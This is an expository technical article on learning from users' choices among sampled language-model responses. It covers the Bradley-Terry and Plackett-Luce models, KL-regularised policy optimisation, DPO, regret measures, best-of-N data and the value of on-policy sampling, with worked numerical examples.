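# Learning online from users' choices among sampled model responses

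## How the learning loop works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Usually, a person picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to respond in the ways people pick. The method suits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as writing a clear summary or a helpful reply. It is now a standard step in building chat models. Developers can run it once, on a fixed collection of picks, or as a loop in which each round of training changes the responses that people see next.

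A prompt is the text a user gives the model. To respond, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers call the model a *policy*, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The responses drawn for one prompt are the *candidates*. A *choice* is the record of which candidate a person picks after seeing some of them. A thumbs-up on a single response doesn't count as a choice because it doesn't involve a comparison. The *reward model* is a second network that gives any response a score. It is trained so that differences between scores predict which response people will pick.

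Part of the theory comes from research on search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted search engines to learn from users' clicks. Clicks are a poor guide to how good a set of results is, but they can show which of two rankings a user prefers. In a classic bandit problem, a learner tries one option at a time and sees its payoff. Yue and Joachims let the learner try two options and see only which one won, and called this the dueling bandits problem.

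In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought paired choices to deep reinforcement learning. People compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to larger models that summarised Reddit posts.

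### One round

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran the loop in batches of 64 prompts. A simulated rater, built on a large model trained on real human feedback, made their choices, but the steps are the same with people:

1. The policy samples candidates for each prompt. Asghari and colleagues draw every token from the five most probable ones, so that the candidates differ enough for a choice between them to be informative.
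2. The rater sees some of the candidates, two in this case. Ziegler and colleagues showed four, since a person who has already read the prompt can judge extra responses cheaply.
3. The rater picks one, and the system stores the prompt, the responses shown and the pick. It stores no mark out of ten and no reason. Christiano and colleagues also let people call a tie, which counted as half a pick for each side, or declare two clips incomparable, in which case they dropped the comparison.
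4. Training refits the reward model to take in the new choices.
5. Training updates the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The next candidates come from the updated policy.

The loop uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge every sample. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on two million sampled continuations but collected only 5,000 human choices for their writing-style tasks, one for every 400 continuations. The reward model scored the rest. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the final layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. It therefore starts with what the language model has already learned about text and only has to learn what people like.

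### From choices to scores

Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce picks. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a four-point lead 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to choices among more than two responses.

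To fit the reward model, training minimises the log loss, summed over all recorded choices:

loss = −log P(picked response over the other one)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model assigned the user's pick a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it assigned 27%. Each gradient step raises the score of the picked response and lowers the score of the other, by more when the reward model gave the pick a low probability. This works even when people disagree. If 70% of them pick A and 30% pick B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and at that lead the model predicts that exactly 70% will pick A.

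Predictions depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those scores doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries scored zero on average.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong because it implies that anyone more likely than not to pick A over B, and B over C, will also tend to pick A over C. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point to evidence that people's decisions break this rule, especially when choices from different groups are pooled. They also note that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only around 70% of choices correctly. A good part of the missing 30% is probably disagreement that no scoring rule could predict, since the researchers in the summarisation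 work of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues built some of this noise into their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference in score.

### From scores to a new policy

The simplest plan would be to train the policy to get the highest score it can. But the reward model is reliable only for responses fairly similar to those people have compared, and a policy that pursues the score without limit drifts into text where the score means little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before RLHF:

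J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π, ref)

Here π is the policy and ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over prompts x and the responses y that the policy samples for them, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues also use the penalty to preserve some variety in the responses. In their style tasks, they relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only style.

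Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with score 1 and B with score 0, the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and β is 1. Staying with the reference policy gives an average score of 0.5 and no penalty, so the objective is 0.5. Always answering A gives a score of 1 and a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so the objective is 0.31. The objective is highest, at 0.62, when the policy answers A 73% of the time, which gives an average score of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11.

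In general, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score:

best(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(x, y) = β log(best(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this in place of the reward in J makes the reference policy cancel, and for a single prompt what remains is

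J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, best)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals the best policy.

The formula also shows how much the result depends on the reference policy. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. A response that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy needs a score about 6.9β points higher to become equally likely.

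Developers approach this solution by gradient steps because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute for a real language model. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well after the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used a general-purpose algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Asghari and colleagues use their own rule, which measures the penalty relative to a running average of the policy's recent weights.

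### A round in numbers

For the same two responses, the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. It therefore predicts that the user will pick A with probability 0.73, but the user picks B.

The loss on this choice is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A gradient step raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the reward model had given A. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.37, so A drops from 1 to about 0.63 and B rises from 0 to about 0.37. If the user had picked A, as the reward model predicted, each score would have moved by only 0.13.

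With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the best policy gave A 73% of the time under the old scores and gives A 57% of the time under the new ones. A's share equals the reward model's prediction here only because β is 1 and the reference policy is even. A second pick of B would move the scores to 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B and lower A's share to 43%.

The choice of β changes how much one pick matters:

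| β | Policy's share for A before the pick | After the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.99 | 0.94 |

The user has just rejected A, but at β = 0.1 the policy still answers A almost every time. This is because A still has the higher score, and when β is small, even a small difference in score makes the higher-scoring response much more likely.

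Real training differs from this sketch in two ways. One network produces all the scores, so a step taken for one prompt also shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts. This is how a few thousand choices can shape behaviour on prompts nobody has judged. The policy also moves only one or a few steps towards the best policy in each round.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to show that if a policy is the best one for some reward, then β log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) equals that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so the constant cancels and this log-ratio can serve as the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy directly on the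 choices, with the loss −log σ(β log[π(w | x)/ref(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x)/ref(l | x)]), where w is the picked response, l is the other one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each step makes w more probable and l less probable, and the step is larger when the implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. If training could minimise each loss perfectly, DPO would produce the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. DPO is simpler to run because it needs no sampling during training, though developers can also use it in a loop and collect new choices between updates.

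### Offline, periodic and online learning

The steps of the loop leave open how often the policy changes while choices come in. Asghari and colleagues compare three schedules.

In offline learning, the starting model produces every response that people will judge. Training fits the reward model only after all the choices have been collected, and then optimises the policy. The policy still samples new responses during optimisation, but the reward model scores them and no person sees them.

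Periodic learning retrains the model at intervals, which Asghari and colleagues set at 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Each time, they train a new reward model and a new policy on all the choices so far, starting from the original weights. The new policy then produces the responses for the next 400 batches.

In online learning, both models change a little after every small batch, here 64 choices, without restarting from scratch. The responses people judge are therefore always *on-policy*, meaning they come from the current policy. The update schedule also affects coverage, which is how well the collected data include the responses a good policy would give.

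Other papers use these words differently, which makes older ones easy to misread. Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly sent large batches of comparisons to their raters and retrained on everything collected so far. They called this offline, but it is periodic by the definitions above. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" for a schedule in which the policy changed continuously while the reward model was fitted once at the start and refitted nineteen times, which is between periodic and online. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses "online iterative RLHF" for both periodic and online learning, depending on how many choices each iteration collects. For loops that use DPO, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls the loop online if each policy supplies a single pair of responses, and iterative if it supplies a large batch.

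Meta tuned its Llama 2 chat model in periodic rounds. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers collected new choices with the latest version of the model before each new round, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy's responses differ from those the reward model was trained on.

### Regret and the final policy

People can judge a learner by the policy it ends with, or by everything it gave its users along the way. Both measures start from the gap between a policy and the best one, J(best) − J(π), where J now uses people's true scores and not the reward model's estimates of them. Xie and colleagues ask for a final policy whose gap is below some small number. *Regret* adds up the gaps of all the policies used in rounds 1 to T:

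regret(T) = [J(best) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(best) − J(π_T)]

If the true scores in the two-response case are 1 and 0, a policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, so ten rounds add 3.1 to the regret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the same two measures for a learner whose users edit responses.

When a person sees two responses at once, papers differ on which of them count toward the learner's regret. Yue and Joachims count both. For each response, they take the probability that the best option would beat it and subtract one half. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, calls the sum strong regret and adds a weak version that counts only the better of the two responses. If the best option would beat one response 60% of the time and the other 80%, the round adds 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 to the strong regret but only 0.1 to the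 weak. A common variant, described in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), averages the two amounts and gives 0.2. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), counts only the learner's own policy, although its algorithm draws the second response from the reference policy. Under that definition, a poor second response adds nothing to the regret, even though the user sees it. Because these definitions differ, regret figures from different papers are often not comparable.

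A learner with low regret can still be unreliable at identifying the best option. In a simpler setting, a learner shows one response per round for 1,000 rounds, choosing between two styles that satisfy users 55% and 45% of the time. If it alternates between them, it uses the worse style 500 times and satisfies 50 fewer users on average than if it had always used the better one. By the end, the chance that the worse style has the higher observed satisfaction rate is below one in a thousand. If the learner uses the worse style only 20 times, it satisfies only about 2 fewer users, but that chance rises to almost one in five because it has so little data on the worse style.

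Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved a general version of this for learners that choose among a fixed list of options. The smaller the upper bound on a learner's regret, the larger the lower bound on the expected gap of its final pick. If regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate, the final gap can shrink no faster than a power of that number. Trying every option equally often makes the final gap shrink exponentially, but regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. These rates describe the long run, and Bubeck and colleagues found that low-regret strategies can also end with the better pick when the number of rounds is small or moderate. Low regret can also limit the final gap, because a learner that recommends an option drawn at random from its past rounds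 has an expected gap equal to its average regret per round.

Which measure matters depends on whom a bad response harms. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a medical trial, where every patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the formula that is eventually sold matters. Learning from live users is closer to the trial, because they have to use whatever responses the current policy gives them. Paid raters are more like the cream's testers, because a bad response takes them only a little time to read and the developer cares mainly about the final policy.

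## What a pick among several responses reveals

Once a rater has read a prompt, developers can show them several responses at once and ask for the best one or a full ranking. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model, which covers only pairs, to give probabilities for both kinds of answer.

### The Plackett-Luce model

Suppose a person sees a set S of responses to one prompt. The probability that they pick response i is

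P(i from S) = exp(r(i)) / [sum of exp(r(j)) over every j in S]

The model assumes that users pick each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose four responses have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.73, so the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06. Users pick the best response less than half the time, so a single pick is weak evidence of which response is best.

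Under the model, a person ranks the responses by picking the best one, setting it aside, picking the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of a full ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. The correct ranking, A-B-C-D, has a probability of 0.47 × 0.55 × 0.73, or about 19%, and the exact reverse has a probability of 0.5%. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible rankings would have a probability of 4.2%.

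Training on a pick uses the same log loss as before. If the person picks B, a gradient step raises B's score in proportion to 0.71, the total probability the model had given to the other three. It lowers the scores of A, C and D in proportion to their probabilities of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.06.

### How much one pick can convey

A choice with k possible outcomes conveys at most log₂ k bits, and it conveys that much when the outcomes are equally likely. The last column of this table gives a more practical measure. It shows how many comparisons of random pairs from a set would estimate the score differences as precisely as one answer in each format, assuming all the responses in the set are equally good. The figures come from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity.

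| Format | Most it can convey | Worth in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from a pair | 1 bit | 1 |
| Pick among four | 2 bits | 1.5 |
| Pick among eight | 3 bits | 1.75 |
| Full ranking of four | 4.6 bits | 3.8 |

A pick among k responses gives as much information as 2(k − 1)/k pairwise choices. This is always less than two, however large k is, because the pick leaves most of the comparisons in the set unresolved. If a user picks C, for example, we don't learn whether they preferred A to B.

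*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves a related result for a learner that shows k of n options per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find an option that would beat the best one with probability above 1/2 − ε. If people pick one option per round, the number of rounds needed grows as (n/ε²) log(1/δ), regardless of k. A larger set tests more options at once, but each is less likely to win, and the two effects cancel. If people instead rank their top m options, the number of rounds needed falls by a factor of m. These growth rates don't rule out a constant gain such as the factor of 1.5 above. The result also treats the options' scores as unrelated, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from one response to similar ones.

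### Splitting a pick into pairs

Most training code takes pairs of responses as input, so developers often convert a pick among several responses into pairs. If a person picks B from responses A, B, C and D, the data set gains three records: B over A, B over C and B over D. Developers also convert rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI turned each ranking of K responses into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, according to *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025).

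Under Plackett-Luce, the conversion still recovers the scores. A record that compares A with B arises only when one of them wins. Given that one of them did, the probability that it was A is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

because the sum over the whole set cancels. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, and the scores of C and D have dropped out. In 1,000 picks from the example, A wins about 474 times and B about 287 times. The data set then holds 761 comparisons between A and B, and A wins 62% of them, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a lead of 0.5. The other 239 picks add no comparison between A and B.

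Saha and Gopalan show that this works even when the learner chooses each set based on earlier picks. Once A and B have won v times between them, the chance that A's share of those wins exceeds its true value by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²). After 200 such wins, the chance that A's share is at least ten percentage points too high is below 2%.

However, the three records are not independent evidence, because they come from one decision. A pick that produces "B over A" always produces "B over C" as well. Training that treats the records as independent raises B's score in proportion to 1.18, when the pick justifies only 0.71. With k equally good responses, counting the pairs separately overstates the evidence by a factor of k/2. For four responses, this doubles the apparent precision and makes error bars about 30% too narrow.

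This does not necessarily distort the scores. If people choose repeatedly from the same four responses, both methods set the difference between two responses' scores to the logarithm of the ratio of their wins. The false precision causes harm when a learner uses its own uncertainty to decide which responses to show next. One remedy is to pair the winner with one randomly chosen loser. This keeps the odds correct and leaves one record per pick, but it discards information.

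*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that splitting a full ranking into pairs and fitting it as a whole both converge on the true scores. Fitting the whole ranking has a smaller error once the data set is large.

### Near-copies and cycles

The cancellation relies on the strong assumption that adding a response to the set never changes the odds between two others. The Plackett-Luce model follows if each response's appeal is its score plus a random term, the person picks the response with the highest total, and the random terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The random terms of two nearly identical responses are not independent, because whatever makes a person like one makes them like the other.

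Suppose 60% of people prefer A to C, and the policy also samples A′, which is A with a few words changed. The people who prefer A's approach now split their votes, so A and A′ get 30% each and C gets 40%. Given the head-to-head result, Plackett-Luce would have predicted 37.5% each for A and A′ and 25% for C. A model fitted to the three-way picks scores C 0.29 points above A and predicts that C would win 57% of direct comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. Splitting the picks into pairs produces the same error because it uses the same odds. Showing only A and C avoids the problem because no third response draws votes away.

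Pairs have a subtler weakness, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle when people disagree. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit is a three-way tie that predicts 50% for every pair. Picks among all three responses can't reveal the cycle either, because each response gets a third of them.

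If we add a near-copy of B and compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores change even though nobody's opinion has. A beats both versions of B, so its score rises to about 0.17, while C's falls to −0.17. The model then predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, although 67% of people prefer C.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that duplicate responses can distort the standard fit. The fit ranks responses by the average share of comparisons they win, so a response gains whenever the data contain extra copies of a rival it beats. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the data set. In a case study on a single prompt, with language models in place of human raters, adding near-copies changed the standard fit's scores much more than the weighted fit's. The problem is particularly relevant to the learning loop because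 candidates sampled from one policy often resemble each other.

Procaccia and colleagues also proved that pooled choices are not enough to determine people's average score, even with two people, two responses and unlimited data. If both people pick A over B 55% of the time, each scores A higher by 0.2 points. If one picks A 99.9% of the time and the other 10.1%, the pooled figure is still 55%, but A's average lead is 2.4 points.

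### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

If no set of scores reproduces people's choices, training still returns scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that these scores define the closest Bradley-Terry model, meaning the one with the smallest average KL divergence between real and predicted choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The near-copy above had an effect because it changed how often A's good match-ups appeared.

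A test of the result used two artificial data sets, one that obeyed Bradley-Terry and one that did not, with the same closest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were about equally close to that model's scores in both. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the data set that obeyed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 in the other. The error in the scores kept shrinking as data were added, but more data cannot remove the part of the prediction error that comes from using the wrong model.

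Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties of a data set that determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. *Margin* is the gap between the target scores of two responses. When it is wide, a moderate estimation error won't flip their order. *Connectivity* is how well the training pairs constrain the test pairs. It is low if two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

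Both margins and connectivity mattered on real data. Reward models were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested on general instruction-following prompts. HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, had larger margins than SHP, but SHP had more than four times the connectivity. The reward model trained on SHP was right on 78% of test pairs, and the one trained on HH-RLHF was right on 74%. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, gave the best result, 82%, but it had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same collection.

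### When the best response always wins

Many developers build preference pairs by best-of-N sampling. They draw N responses from a model, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. The judge is often another reward model, which, unlike a person, gives the same answer every time. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data if the judge never errs.

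The clean case is one where the rejected response comes from a separate draw, independent of the N candidates. The fit then has an exact target:

r(y) = log [P(y is the best of N) / P(y in a single draw)] + constant

Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If no single response is very common, the target is approximately (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. The target for a response at the 90th percentile is then higher than for one at the 50th by 0.59 points with N = 2, by 1.8 with N = 4 and by 8.8 with N = 16.

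The scores always rank responses correctly, but the gap between two scores depends on how often the model produces responses of intermediate quality. If it seldom does, a far better response scores only slightly higher. If the reference policy is the model that supplied the samples and β is 1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is exactly the best-of-N distribution. In online learning, a response at the 90th percentile may drop to the 50th as the policy improves, so choices from different rounds pull its score towards different values.

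In practice, both responses usually come from the same N candidates, and then no finite Bradley-Terry scores fit the data. If y is better than y′, y′ can never win a set that contains both, so y wins every recorded comparison between them. Bradley-Terry can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in scores. Training can therefore always lower the loss by spreading the scores further apart, and their final spread depends on limits built into the network and on when training stops. This doesn't happen when the other response is drawn independently of the set, because a mediocre response can win a weak set and then be paired with a better one.

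For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues proved that the practical methods approach the independent targets as N grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) if the rejected response is chosen at random, and exponentially if it is the worst. The problem doesn't arise at any N if people's picks are inconsistent in the way Plackett-Luce describes, because the worse response then sometimes wins, and the gap between the two scores can be inferred from how often it does.

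#### Choosing N

Margins grow roughly in proportion to N, but a larger N also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses, which reduces connectivity. When the loser is chosen at random, both responses in a pair come from the bottom half of the model's range only if all N candidates do. This happens 25% of the time with N = 2, 6% with N = 4, and about once in 65,000 times with N = 16. With a large N, the reward model therefore learns little about how to order mediocre responses.

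The best N therefore depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with independent losers, large sets were more accurate when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N. At 131,072 pairs, it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

A second experiment used responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a strong reward model as the judge. Larger sets again helped most when there were few pairs, but with more pairs, N = 2 only matched their accuracy and never exceeded it. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

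Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N if labels are scarce, but a small N with more pairs if labels are easy to collect and generation is the bottleneck. In the example, N = 2 needed half as many generated responses (16,384 rather than 32,768).

The advice for scarce labels is less convincing when people supply them, because it counts each best-of-16 judgement as one label. To make 2,048 of these judgements, people would have to read 32,768 responses, twice as many as for the 8,192 pairs. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons; the log₂ N that the paper suggests is the number of rounds. Running a knockout for each of the 2,048 judgements would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as with pairs.

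Developers can also change which responses users choose among. The margin between two responses grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality, so developers benefit from sampling more responses in the quality range where distinctions matter. On a safety data set, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, while adding high-scoring responses reduced it substantially.

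### Training on picks and rankings directly

Tang and Feng avoid the conversion into pairs. Their method, ranked choice preference optimization, extends DPO to any model of how people choose from a set. For a single pick under Plackett-Luce, the loss is

−log [exp(s(w)) / sum of exp(s(i)) over the set]

where w is the picked response and s is the log-ratio that DPO uses as a score. With two responses this is the DPO loss. If people name their top few in order, the losses for the successive picks add up.

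They also try a different choice model, a version of the Mallows model, in which a response's chance of being picked depends only on its place in the quality ranking. Each step down the ranking multiplies that chance by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, four responses have chances of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, however much they differ in quality.

The experiments used a reward model in place of human raters to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A GPT-4.1-mini judge then compared the resulting answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. The figures in the last column are adjusted for response length.

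| Choice model | Feedback | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Plackett-Luce | Single pick | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows | Single pick | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows | Top two | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Moving from pairs to single picks under Plackett-Luce raised the win rate by eight points, but the gain disappeared in the length-controlled win rate, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The Mallows model did as well on pairs as Plackett-Luce did on picks, so the assumption about how people choose mattered as much as the number of responses they saw. On a second base model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the best Mallows variant beat DPO on raw win rate, 59.8% to 56.1%, but lost on length-controlled win rate, 55.6% to 58.0%.

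*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) makes the clearest theoretical case for larger sets. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, shows a set S_t of up to K responses and gets a ranking that follows the Plackett-Luce model. Each response's score in that model is a weighted sum of its d known features, and the learner has to find the weights.

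The M-AUPO algorithm chooses the set of responses whose ranking should give the most information. It scores each pair by multiplying p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, by a measure of how much the two differ in features that past comparisons have left uncertain. A set's value is the sum of its pairs' scores divided by the number of responses. M-AUPO starts with the highest-scoring pair and keeps adding the response that raises the value most. It stops when the set has K responses or when any addition would lower the value.

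After T rounds, the expected gap between the best policy's score and the learner's is, up to logarithmic factors and terms that fade faster, at most

(d/T) × √(1/|S₁| + … + 1/|S_T|)

If every set has K responses, this equals d/√(KT). Going from two responses to eight halves the bound, or reaches the same bound in a quarter of the rounds. Earlier bounds for rankings stayed the same or grew as K increased. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of d/(K√T). The two results differ by a factor of √K, so larger sets could help more than the algorithm's guarantee shows.

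In simulations with five features and 100 possible responses per prompt, the gap after 200 rounds shrank steadily as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5, M-AUPO ended with a gap of 0.02 to 0.04, and no other method got below 0.07. Further experiments used two collections of real questions and answers, with a reward model producing the rankings. Larger sets again reduced the gap, and with K = 3 M-AUPO ended at 0.22 and 0.17, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for the best alternatives. Splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in the simulations than fitting them whole, because the value of a set could then be computed exactly and with little computation.

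All of this assumes that people rank every response they see. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who only picks one response, and Saha and Gopalan's result suggests that single picks would not bring a comparable gain.

### The cost of reading more responses

None of these experiments accounts for the effort of reading the responses. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to small sets because people struggle to hold many options in mind, and they cite advice to compare no more than seven. A response's position is also more likely to affect the user's pick in a longer list.

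In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked 960 people to choose between two responses at a time. They capped each session at 10 text or 20 image comparisons, partly to keep the mental load manageable, but a session still took about seven and a half minutes. Because people only compared pairs, the study doesn't show how the burden grows with the number of responses shown at once.

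A rough calculation shows when larger sets make better use of a user's time. Suppose that users spend time only on reading, and that the prompt takes c times as long to read as one response. A pick among k responses then takes as long as reading k + c responses and, by the measure in the first table, is worth 2(k − 1)/k pairs. Three responses yield more pairs per unit of time than two only if c is above 1, and four yield more than two only if c is above 2.

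Summarisation easily meets this condition because the rater has to read a long post before judging several short summaries. A chat user who has just written the prompt doesn't need to reread it, so c is close to zero and a pair yields the most information per minute of reading. A full ranking of four would yield nearly twice as much as a pair for the same amount of reading, but sorting four responses can take up to five comparisons, and few users are likely to do that mid-conversation.

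## Why the sampled responses should come from the current policy

People also give more useful feedback in the same amount of time when they compare on-policy responses, which come from the current policy, than when they compare off-policy ones, which come from an older version or a different model. This is because a reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, but training uses it to score whatever the policy produces next.

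Suppose a policy's answers are all either 100 or 150 words long. The ideal length is 200 words, and an answer loses points in proportion to the square of its distance from the ideal, with 0.25 points lost at 50 words off and 1 point at 100 words off. People then pick the 150-word answer over the 100-word one 68% of the time. A reward model that adds 0.75 points for every 50 words fits these choices perfectly, so training makes the answers longer. The reward model predicts that a 300-word answer would beat a 150-word one 90% of the time, but people would pick it only 32% of the time.

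More comparisons of 100-word answers with 150-word answers would make the figure of 0.75 more precise but would not reduce the error at 300 words. Comparisons of 250-word answers with 300-word answers would soon reveal that error, because people pick the shorter answer 68% of the time and the reward model predicts 32%.

### The premises of the argument

A reward model is reliable only near the responses people have compared, and optimisation moves the policy away from those responses. The KL penalty and on-policy sampling both address this problem. The penalty slows the movement, and on-policy sampling lets people keep comparing the responses the policy produces as it changes.

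In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reliable their reward models were by splitting their human comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as the mistaken preference for length in the example above, which each half of the choices would produce.

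Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured accuracy more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They treated a large preference model's judgments as the truth and trained a smaller preference model on its labels for a fixed set of responses. As they trained a policy against the smaller model, that model became less accurate on the policy's new responses. The new responses' distance from the training data may not be the only cause, because better responses are also harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on responses from every stage, but it still agreed with people less often on comparisons between trained policies' responses (67%) than on comparisons between early models' responses (74%).

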